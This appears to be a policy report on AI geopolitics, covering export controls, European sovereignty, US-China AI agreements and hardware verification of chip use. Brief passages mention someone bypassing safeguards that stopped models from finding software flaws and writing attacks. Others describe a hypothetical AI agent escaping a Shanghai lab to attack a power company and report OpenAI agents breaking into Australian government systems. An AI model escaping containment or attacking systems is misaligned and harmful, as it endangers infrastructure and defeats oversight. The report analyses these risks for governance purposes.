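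Soviet computing suggests that self-reliance under export controls can go badly. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of developing their own designs. Copying saved effort and gave them access to a lot of existing software, but IBM had moved on to a new series before the first copies were ready. Distillation could likewise keep Chinese developers behind, always learning from the previous American model. But China's chances of succeeding are much better because it has competing private companies, a large consumer market and a huge electronics industry, all of which the Soviet Union lacked.

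Some companies also broke CoCom's rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, after misrepresenting the equipment's capabilities in their export papers. Analysts still disagree about how much the sale helped, because Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter. As with Megaspeed, the authorities acted years after shipments began.

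Today's controls are riskier for the United States than CoCom's were, for two reasons. China can retaliate by withholding minerals that American manufacturers need, while the Soviet Union could do little to hurt Western industry. Washington also now often decides alone what to control and applies its rules to foreign companies, whereas CoCom's members had to agree on what to control.

CoCom helped the West keep its lead in electronics, but it didn't prevent an arms race. The Soviet Union partly compensated for weaker technology by building more weapons, and by the late 1970s it had more nuclear warheads than the United States.

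### A wider gap and the risk of war

The gap in compute is a ratio, so it can widen while China's military abilities also grow. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in 2027 and 300 in 2030. Under strict enforcement and slow Chinese production, the gap would widen from 12:1 to 17:1, but China's compute would still rise from about 8 units to nearly 18. Some dangerous uses need very little compute. If an attack on unpatched software costs about $1,000, as Epoch AI found for GLM-5.3, a country can carry out thousands of them without a large data centre.

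Whether the gap is growing or shrinking may affect the risk of war more than its size. A state that expects to become relatively stronger has reason to wait, while one that expects to fall further behind may prefer a confrontation now. If Chinese leaders thought that strict enforcement would leave them at a 12 to 1 disadvantage in 2027 but that their own factories would reduce this to 5 to 1 by 2030, they could wait. If they expected the gap to widen to 17 to 1, they would have more reason to act early. Slow progress in Chinese chip-making, which supporters of controls hope for, could therefore be more dangerous than fast progress, at least for a few years.

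Taiwan is the most likely place for this to happen. FP Analytics and Triolo both fear that Beijing might move against the island if American companies seemed close to AGI. Export controls also reduce what China would lose by doing so. China has a strong interest in keeping Taiwan's factories running if it buys its best chips there, but if it can't buy them, a shutdown would mostly deprive the United States.

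A narrow gap is also dangerous because companies in a close race have less time for safety work. The transactional policy aims to limit both problems by letting Chinese companies use American chips in places where Washington could monitor how much they used and switch the chips off in a crisis. But Washington's ability to do so would give Beijing the same reason it has now to build its own chips.

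## Technological sovereignty and accountable governance

America's allies also fear that Washington could switch off technology they depend on. Something close to that happened in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models worldwide because of an American order, cutting off companies and governments in allied countries. Europe would be harder to coerce if it controlled more of its own AI, but it might also become another competitor in the AI race. Owning AI also does not guarantee accountable governance, meaning arrangements under which those who build, buy or use AI must answer to courts, legislatures, auditors or the public.

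### Sovereignty, self-sufficiency and autonomy

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to use and govern key technologies without another state being able to cut it off or dictate terms. Self-sufficiency is more demanding because it requires a state to make everything it needs at home. A country that buys American chips, stores copies of trained models within its borders and can keep its hospitals running through a cut-off is far from self-sufficient, but it has a fair amount of sovereignty.

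Strategic autonomy is a state's ability to set and carry out its own foreign and defence policy. Exercising it takes soldiers, ammunition and political agreement as well as technology, but a lack of technological sovereignty can undermine it. Csernatoni gives the example of Starlink, the American satellite network that Ukraine uses for communications. In March 2025 it emerged that Washington was willing to use its control of the network to put pressure on Ukraine. A government that could lose its communications this way is less free to reject a peace deal it dislikes.

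The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines sovereignty broadly, as the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while relying less on risky suppliers. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, rules out isolation and protectionism and calls its approach "open strategic autonomy". By its figures, the EU still relies on outside providers for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, and makes about 10 percent of the world's chips. European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

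### The June 2026 controls and America's allies

The American order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models, even a foreigner working legally in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that officials acted after someone bypassed the safeguards that stopped the models from finding unknown software flaws and writing attacks. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners from this requirement for the more specialised model. Foreign customers regained access to the other model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

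Most users were therefore cut off for less than three weeks, but they had almost no protection. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who rented the models through a large cloud platform were cut off too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Customers had no warning and usually no claim for compensation. At first, Washington made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

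A cut-off can also leave a country exposed to hackers. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, point out that attackers can still use open-weight models or access closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts. A hospital could lose its best defensive tool while the criminals attacking it could still use AI.

A cautious ally would plan for another cut-off, though one episode doesn't prove that Washington will impose one. The government still has the legal power to do so, and other leading developers have reportedly accepted its right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. An executive order of June 2026 also set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. American laboratories have good reason to resist another cut-off, because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

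### What a country can build for itself

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to training its own frontier models. These two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

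However, better methods alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so training that took 100 units of compute in 2023 would take fewer than 5 three years later. A determined country can therefore build a model that matches last year's. Such a model is enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts, though perhaps not against an attacker with a newer model.

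They recommend that smaller states buy a cheaper set of abilities. The first three columns of the table summarise their proposals, and the last covers how each proposal would affect accountability.

| What the state controls | Rough cost | Main protection | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres for running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Services survive the loss of a foreign model | Domestic courts and auditors can obtain records |
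| Its own data, with legal power to inspect AI systems | Modest | Foreign companies see less sensitive data | Inspectors can examine systems in use |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Small languages are not neglected | Little by itself |
| Staff who can test and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state can judge what it buys | Regulators can check suppliers' claims |

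Open-weight models make the best fallback because no government can recall a copy. But running a copy takes chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. At about $31,000 each, 64 chips would cost about $2 million, and a national service would need many such sets. Governments would also be wise to download copies in advance, since in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models.

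Britain has followed much of this advice. It raised its public AI computing capacity about tenfold within a year. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a single frontier cluster draws at least 25 times as much, and British users still lost access to Anthropic's models in June. Woodward and Rogoyski infer that a country this well resourced is still exposed mainly on the diplomatic side, and that it should negotiate guarantees of access much as countries do for energy.

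Their cost figures are rough, and their case for the danger relies heavily on one episode. The conclusion about frontier training is better supported, because even if a small state could spend ten times what they suggest, those few billion dollars would buy only about one frontier cluster, and the leaders would soon have larger ones.

### Managed interdependence

A country that cannot be fully independent can still choose whom it depends on and for what. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues call this "managed interdependence" in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026). They divide AI into layers, from minerals and electricity through chips, cloud services and data to models and applications. Almost no country can control every layer. Even the United States imports most of its critical minerals and relies on Taiwan for advanced chips.

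They would have a government ask four questions about each layer:

- Would a disruption hold up everything else?
- Could the government improve its position within about three to five years?
- Do other suppliers exist?
- If not, could contracts or technical design limit the damage?

Advanced chips do badly on the second and third questions. A European government can do little more than keep spares and support alternative suppliers. Cloud storage for health records does better, because European providers exist and the government can require formats that let another company take over. For the EU as a whole, Tanner and colleagues recommend building data centres where energy is cheap and researchers are plentiful, rather than spreading them across all member states.

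Having several suppliers protects a country only if they don't all fail together. Suppose each of two AI companies has a 5 percent chance of a technical failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 0.25 percent. But if both companies are American and there is a 5 percent chance that Washington orders both to stop, having a second supplier doesn't reduce that risk. Tanner and colleagues noted in February 2026, before the June withdrawal, that contracts offer limited protection in a geopolitical crisis.

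Brookings, which published their work, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which would profit if countries kept buying from abroad. Brookings says the money did not influence the findings, and the main finding agrees with Woodward and Rogoyski's. But the companies' interest is a reason to examine closely how dependent on foreign suppliers the plan would leave countries.

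The EU already practises managed interdependence. In the same month that the Commission set out its plans for sovereignty, the *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association, reported that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. Europe also has bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines that chip factories need.

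### Csernatoni's case for rules and investment

Csernatoni wants Europe to do more than manage its dependence. She hopes her mix of strict rules, heavy investment and democratic oversight of military AI would also help avert an arms race, but her evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

| Step in the argument | Her support | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Europe lags mainly because it lacks capital, a unified market and its own infrastructure | The EU attracted $8 billion of AI venture capital in 2023, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China | Shows a large gap, but not what caused it |
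| Public money can build a technology industry | American public funding helped create the internet and GPS | Good historical evidence, though much of the money was military |
| Looser rules weaken accountability | The Commission dropped a law on liability for harm caused by AI | Well supported |
| Strict rules create trust, which speeds up adoption | Little direct evidence | Mostly asserted |
| Common rules for dual-use AI would help to avert an arms race | A list of measures, but no account of how rivals would respond | Asserted |

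The first step is less certain than the figures make it seem, because Europe's rules may be part of the reason investors put less money there. Csernatoni concedes that Europe's reputation for strictness, deserved or not, deters founders and investors. Many of her figures also come from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy, in which, by her own account, he blamed much of Europe's trouble on inconsistent and restrictive regulation.

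The claim about trust has a similar problem. Draghi found that six years after the EU's strict data-protection law took effect, only 11 percent of EU firms used AI. Adoption might have been even lower without the law, but trust had clearly not led to widespread use of AI.

She is right that the American government took early risks in Silicon Valley that private investors would not, but she traces this spending partly to the Cold War contest for technological supremacy. Silicon Valley is therefore an awkward model for a plan to avoid an arms race, because its public investment succeeded during a military rivalry.

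Csernatoni's proposal for dual-use AI would have the EU set common criteria for deciding which systems have potential military uses, sort them by risk, license them, and apply the same export rules and buyer checks in every member state. This could stop a European company from supplying an aggressor through whichever country had the weakest controls. It could also help outsiders understand what Europe was building, if the EU published the criteria and enough of the results.

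She does not explain why Russia or China would arm less as a result. She also wants Europe to have advanced military AI, and warns that failing to build it would be worse than building it. European leaders might see democratic oversight as proof of their good intentions, but a rival might mainly notice the new weapons.

### Exemptions and delays in Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act does not provide the oversight of military AI that Csernatoni wants. Article 2 exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by governments or private companies. A model used in a hospital can therefore come under the Act while a version adapted solely for an army does not. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU institutions would find it hard to close this gap alone.

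According to Csernatoni, a group of governments led by France pushed for the looser terms, while the European Parliament had wanted to ban most remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. She argues that the exemption effectively allows mass surveillance at protests and borders. Whether it does depends largely on what a government can call national security, because the Act still covers ordinary policing.

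The EU has also loosened or delayed some of its civilian rules. In early 2025 the Commission abandoned the proposed AI liability directive, which would have let courts presume, in certain cases, that an AI system had caused a victim's harm. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program, for example, would not have had to prove exactly how the software reached its decision. Critics feared the directive would overlap with existing laws and raise companies' costs. Those laws still cover some injuries, but Csernatoni finds gaps for discrimination, breaches of personal rights and purely financial losses.

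The next step, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was a November 2025 proposal to lighten the burden of the AI Act itself. It led to the amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2026, not all of which favoured industry. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that negotiators postponed the deadline for national regulatory sandboxes to August 2027, but also banned AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent. They shortened the grace period for companies to meet transparency rules for AI-generated content, setting a deadline of 2 December 2026. In October, member governments agreed a position on simplifying the rules for data protection, privacy and reporting cyber incidents, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

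These changes reduce paperwork for European companies and weaken some forms of accountability, but they do not make Europe much more independent, because its companies still need foreign chips.

### The Technological Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a package to address that dependence. It contains two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with plans for open-source software and for AI in the energy system. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the main sums. The Commission is aiming for €200 billion of investment in data centres by 2036 and €120 billion of extra investment in chips. Cloud services, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres) would receive €100 billion, and open-source software €2 billion over seven years.

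These sums total €422 billion if none overlap. That is about $490 billion at the exchange rate in The National's *Making our own choices EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty* (2026), or three-quarters of the AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026 alone. Most of the €422 billion is money the Commission hopes to attract, mainly from private investors. Under the first Chips Act, governments and companies announced about €80 billion of investment, but only about €52 billion is under way.

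The Commission wants to raise Europe's data-centre capacity to 65 gigawatts within ten years. At nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, €200 billion would pay for about six gigawatts of AI data centres. Ordinary data centres need fewer expensive chips, but €200 billion still looks small for the goal. The EU also plans four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 AI processors each. Together they would have fewer processors than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000.

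Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, must both approve the two draft laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still lists that act as in progress on 18 November. Several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Members of Parliament quoted in Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) said the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies compete.

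The cloud act would require governments to assess the risks of relying on foreign suppliers and to choose European ones where necessary. The package excludes the Commission's separate initiatives on critical technologies for defence, just as the AI Act excludes military systems. But the Commission expects the chips, cloud services and AI that Europe builds to serve many sectors, including defence. Foreign governments would therefore have reason to take an interest in the new data centres, and there would be no EU-wide rule setting out how European armies may use them.

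### How sovereignty can weaken oversight

Building AI in the name of national security gives officials reasons to keep it secret. They may refuse to tell a court which data a system uses, or stop researchers from publishing its failures, because an enemy could exploit the information. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but officials can also use it to hide waste or mistakes, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference.

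Urgency leaves less time for scrutiny. The Commission has a Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check the evidence behind its proposals. The board's second opinion on *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) was negative overall, although the same file contains a conclusion that the department in charge may proceed. The board received a version of the assessment on 30 April, less than five weeks before the Commission published the package. Parliament has good reason to examine the act carefully, though none of this shows that the act is bad.

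A government that favours a company as a national champion has a conflict of interest when it regulates that company. The French company Mistral develops AI models and has partnered with the German defence firm Helsing to build AI for the battlefield. If Mistral became Europe's only alternative to American models, a regulator might hesitate to suspend one of its products after an accident. Ministers who had staked public money and national prestige on the company might hesitate even more.

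Depending on foreign suppliers weakens oversight too. If a European court orders an American company to hand over records, the records may be abroad, and American law may forbid the company to comply. A government may also enforce its rules less strictly against a supplier whose service it can't do without. The United States has pressed the EU to weaken its digital rules, and the threat of losing access to American services would make that pressure harder to resist.

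Local ownership of data centres doesn't guarantee local control over them. Under a 2024 partnership, the Emirati company G42 owns the data centres while Microsoft runs the cloud services and handles compliance. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the United Arab Emirates has left many decisions about governance and security to an American company.

Technological sovereignty gives a state the power to hold AI companies to account, but doesn't ensure that the state will use it. The best time to secure oversight is before the state pays out funding. The contract for an AI gigafactory could require its operator to keep records, report accidents and admit auditors with security clearance. The body that enforces those terms should be separate from the ministry that invests in the company.

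### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that uses AI to help select targets, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

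AI's role in the strike remains disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Having a human make the final decision is a weak safeguard if that person has no time to check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about half an hour per target. Planners may have chosen many of the targets months earlier, which would have allowed more time for checking but also for the information to go out of date.

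The explanations in the press could all be partly true, and an investigation would need different records to test each of them.

| What may have gone wrong | Records an investigation would need | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone relied on old information about the building | The date and source of each image and report | Those who maintained the target list |
| Someone gave a warning that others ignored | Messages, with the names of senders and recipients | The officers who received it |
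| Maven presented the target misleadingly | The software version, its logs and what the operator saw | Palantir and the officials who approved the system |
| Claude misread or wrongly summarised information | The model's instructions and answers | Anthropic and whoever built the model into Maven |
| Staff had too little time to check | The time spent reviewing each target | The commanders who set the pace |

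The armed forces would have to keep these records from the start, because nobody can reconstruct them later. An investigator from outside the chain of command would need clearance to read them and authority to question suppliers as well as soldiers. The government could withhold details that would help an enemy, but it would have to publish the causes and say who was responsible. The laws of war already require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Without records of how people and software reached a decision, a court would struggle to judge whether the attackers had done so.

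This case is also a warning for Europe that technological sovereignty does not guarantee accountability. The Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic are all American, so the United States had as much technological sovereignty over this system as any state could expect. Congress and American courts have authority over everyone involved, yet nearly nine months later the public still did not know what part AI had played. A European parliament would find it easier to obtain records of its army's use of a system like Maven if the supplier were European rather than American, but it would still need a legal right to see them.

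### More racers or less fear?

Race models suggest that adding competitors makes a race more dangerous, but an independent Europe need not compete. Extending Richardson's equations can show the difference. Suppose the United States and China settle at 2 units of arms each, as in the example where both react mildly. Europe then arms too, with the same costs and grievances, and each power reacts to the combined arms of those it fears.

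| Europe's choice | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| It joins, and all three fear one another | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| It joins, but Europe and the United States don't fear each other | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It keeps a fixed 1 unit, which alarms nobody | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It keeps a fixed 1 unit, which alarms China | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1 |

A third competitor can turn a stable rivalry into an endless build-up. If Europe and the United States remain friends, the build-up stops, but everyone ends up with more arms than before. Building a fixed amount does much less harm, even if it worries China. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, and they leave out the main advantage of independence. A country that cannot be cut off is a less tempting target for coercion, and its leaders have less cause to panic in a crisis.

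Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, did not set off an arms race with the United States. One reason is that in 2004 the two sides agreed to keep Galileo's signals separate from the American military signal, so that American forces could jam Galileo without losing their own. China's system, BeiDou, alarmed Washington more because it freed a potential enemy's forces from relying on an American signal. The fear an independent system causes thus depends on who builds it and whether the builder will accept limits on it.

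Some of Europe's plans, such as computing centres for hospitals and ministries, are close to the fixed amount in the table. Others are competitive. The Commission wants Europe to "reclaim its place in the global race for geoeconomic power", and its 2025 defence white paper warned that Europe had only a limited time to take the lead in military AI and robotics. At its planned scale, Europe is unlikely to become a third frontier power soon, but it could join a narrower race in autonomous weapons much sooner, because drones need far less compute than frontier models.

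Washington can influence how much Europe builds. Woodward and Rogoyski want Washington to publish its criteria for restricting models and to preserve access for allied cyber defenders even when it cuts off other users. Europe's decision to build Galileo suggests that such promises would never be fully credible. But each unexplained cut-off gives European governments another reason to build more than they need for their hospitals and ministries.

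## Limits agreed between rivals

An American law can slow American laboratories, but Chinese leaders have no say in it, can't easily check whether companies obey it, and know that a later Congress could repeal it. An agreement can go further because each government accepts a limit only if the other does too. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, two countries may both prefer a joint pause to a joint race and still race, because neither expects the other to hold back. One country's own rules do little to change that expectation, but an agreement that each side can check might change it.

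An agreement between rivals to limit AI needs a shared interest, a limit on something outsiders can count, and a way to detect cheating in time to respond. The shared interest can be as narrow as avoiding an unintended war, which two governments may both want even if they distrust each other in everything else. The limit has to be countable because outsiders cannot check a promise to develop AI "responsibly".

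The longer a country cheats without being detected, the more it gains. Suppose two equally advanced countries slow their AI research to half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. It gains a month's lead for every two months that it goes undetected. The other country would be three months behind if it noticed after six months, and a year behind if it noticed after two years.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

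American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that each government warn the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls.

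The visit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which the two governments described differently. The White House announcement, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) and says both leaders agreed to the term. But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers only to AI and lists the dialogue and the channel seventh.

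Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is from the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

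| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incidents (September) | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

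The September texts differ only in the name of the technology, but the November ones describe different promises. Xinhua's account presents human control as something Xi called for and does not mention military decisions. Bessent's version is also inconsistent, because he went on to say that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break a rule about any military decision, but perhaps not a rule about major actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

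The incident channel is almost as vague. After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes (2026) noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

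The plans for the dialogue are somewhat clearer. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had promised that the next exchange would be in November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention one.

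The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports.

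Meanwhile, the competition continued. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that the meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders set no date for the dialogue and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

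Some analysts still see value in these small steps. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says that regular contact between the two countries' officials and between their armed forces could stabilize relations more than friendship between two leaders can. But the armed forces promised in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and they have yet to announce one.

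### Preventing accidents and limiting capability

The 2026 agreements are meant to prevent accidents and restrain some military uses of AI. They don't limit how capable either country's AI may become.

The United States and the Soviet Union also began by trying to prevent accidents. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how their ships should signal and manoeuvre near each other. Both measures made it less likely that a misunderstanding would start a war, though neither removed any missiles or ships.

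An AI incident channel could do something similar. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Shanghai laboratory during a test and broke into an American power company. American officials would see an attack from China and might assume the Chinese army had ordered it. A quick warning from Beijing, with instructions for shutting the agent out, could prevent retaliation. The example is realistic because OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government systems in 2026.

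But a government may be reluctant to send such a warning, because it would be admitting a failure and might reveal a weakness in its AI. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to pass it off as an accident. Officials can't warn anyone about an incident that a company hasn't reported to them, and California's frontier AI act gives developers up to 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, which is far too slow for a hotline. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

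Limits on capability demand more openness and carry a larger risk if the other side cheats.

| Measure | What each side would need to reveal | What it risks if the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | What went wrong and how to contain it | Little, because it can still defend itself |
| Shared testing methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities | Little, unless the methods expose weaknesses in its models |
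| Human control of military decisions | How its commanders use AI | Slower reactions in battle |
| A limit on chips or training | Where its chips are and what they are doing | Falling behind, perhaps permanently |

Human control is the hardest of these to check, because an officer who studies each target leaves the same record of approval as one who approves them all without looking. Merely requiring human involvement may also permit too much. If a human makes the final decision in American strikes, as Amodei said, such a rule would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. A stricter rule could set a minimum time for reviewing each target, but in a war neither side would let the other inspect its command centres to check that officers followed it.

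Measures against accidents are worth having even if a rival ignores them, but they don't reduce the reward for building the most powerful AI first. Reducing that reward would take a limit on capability, and each side would need some way to verify that the other was complying.

### Counting chips, inspecting sites and checking use

AI verification currently works best on large data centers. Each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts. Satellites can spot the power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat, but they can't show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model.

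| Method | What it can show | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Location and size of large data centres | In use | Says little about what the chips are doing |
| Factory, sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips exist and where they went | Partly in use | Smuggling and secret production |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips | Proven for weapons, but not part of the 2026 agreements | May expose commercial and military secrets |
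| Saved snapshots of training | Whether a model's training matches its declared history | Proposed | Needs cooperation from chip users |
| Chips that prove how they were used | What each chip did, without revealing everything | Proposed, though some components exist | Rivals must trust the same hardware |

Counting chips is easiest where they are made, because TSMC produces nearly all the leading ones. Smuggled chips are harder to count, as Epoch AI's wide range of estimates shows. China's own chips are also hard to count. The high estimate of Huawei's output that David Feith gave Congress is more than twice the low one. To narrow that range, inspectors would probably have to enter Chinese factories or at least check what leaves them.

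Rivals have accepted on-site inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could check large shipments leaving each plant without touring the production lines. Inspectors at an AI data centre could similarly count and seal chips without seeing the code running on them, but they could not tell from the count what the chips were being used for.

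In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether AI developers were obeying limits on training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, which are the numbers a model learns during training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would test whether those records could have produced the snapshots from a sample of chips. A laboratory that secretly trained a forbidden model would risk leaving snapshots that didn't match any training run it had declared.

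Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for ARIA, a British government research agency. They would put a second processor beside each powerful AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The second processor could certify, for example, that a chip had run a finished model all month and had not trained a new one. It could also block forbidden work.

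Rivals would need a design they all trusted. Commercial security hardware exists, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that it could withstand a hostile state, because chipmakers rush out new products and customers can't easily judge how secure those products are. A government might also fear a hidden back door. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

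Countries could design the hardware together and justify every choice. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, two blocs could each make a security processor. Each chip would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs disagreed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. This might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure.

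Someone would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident inspectors from each bloc, and random tests of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If the tests always recognise a compromised chip, the chance of catching a cheat depends on how many there are:

| Compromised chips | Chance that a test finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
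| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling would therefore be good at catching a country that tampered with enough chips to train a large model in secret, but not a thief, who might need only one compromised chip to copy a model out of the system.

Finally, an international body would have to register chip factories, data centres and the many existing chips that lack the new hardware. Aarne and Petrie think countries could introduce a basic version fairly quickly, but one reliable enough for rivals would take longer. They expect some small stocks of chips to remain outside the system.

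For now, satellites and inspectors could support a rough limit on the size of data centres. A limit on what they do will probably require better hardware, and nothing the two governments announced in 2026 commits them to developing it.

### Chips for Peace and the nuclear comparison

The best-known attempt to adapt nuclear diplomacy to AI is "Chips for Peace", which the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. The name comes from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. That idea led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. O'Keefe wants a group of states, led by the United States and its allies, to make three commitments:

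- Regulate frontier AI at home.
- Share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
- Prevent countries outside the group from undercutting the other two commitments, for example through controls on AI chips.

The plan encourages countries to join by sharing the benefits among members and putting non-members at a disadvantage. It relies on the fact that a few American allies make most of the chips and chip-making machines. Sharing the benefits would also lower the reward for winning the race, which makes a pause easier in Roussel and colleagues' model.

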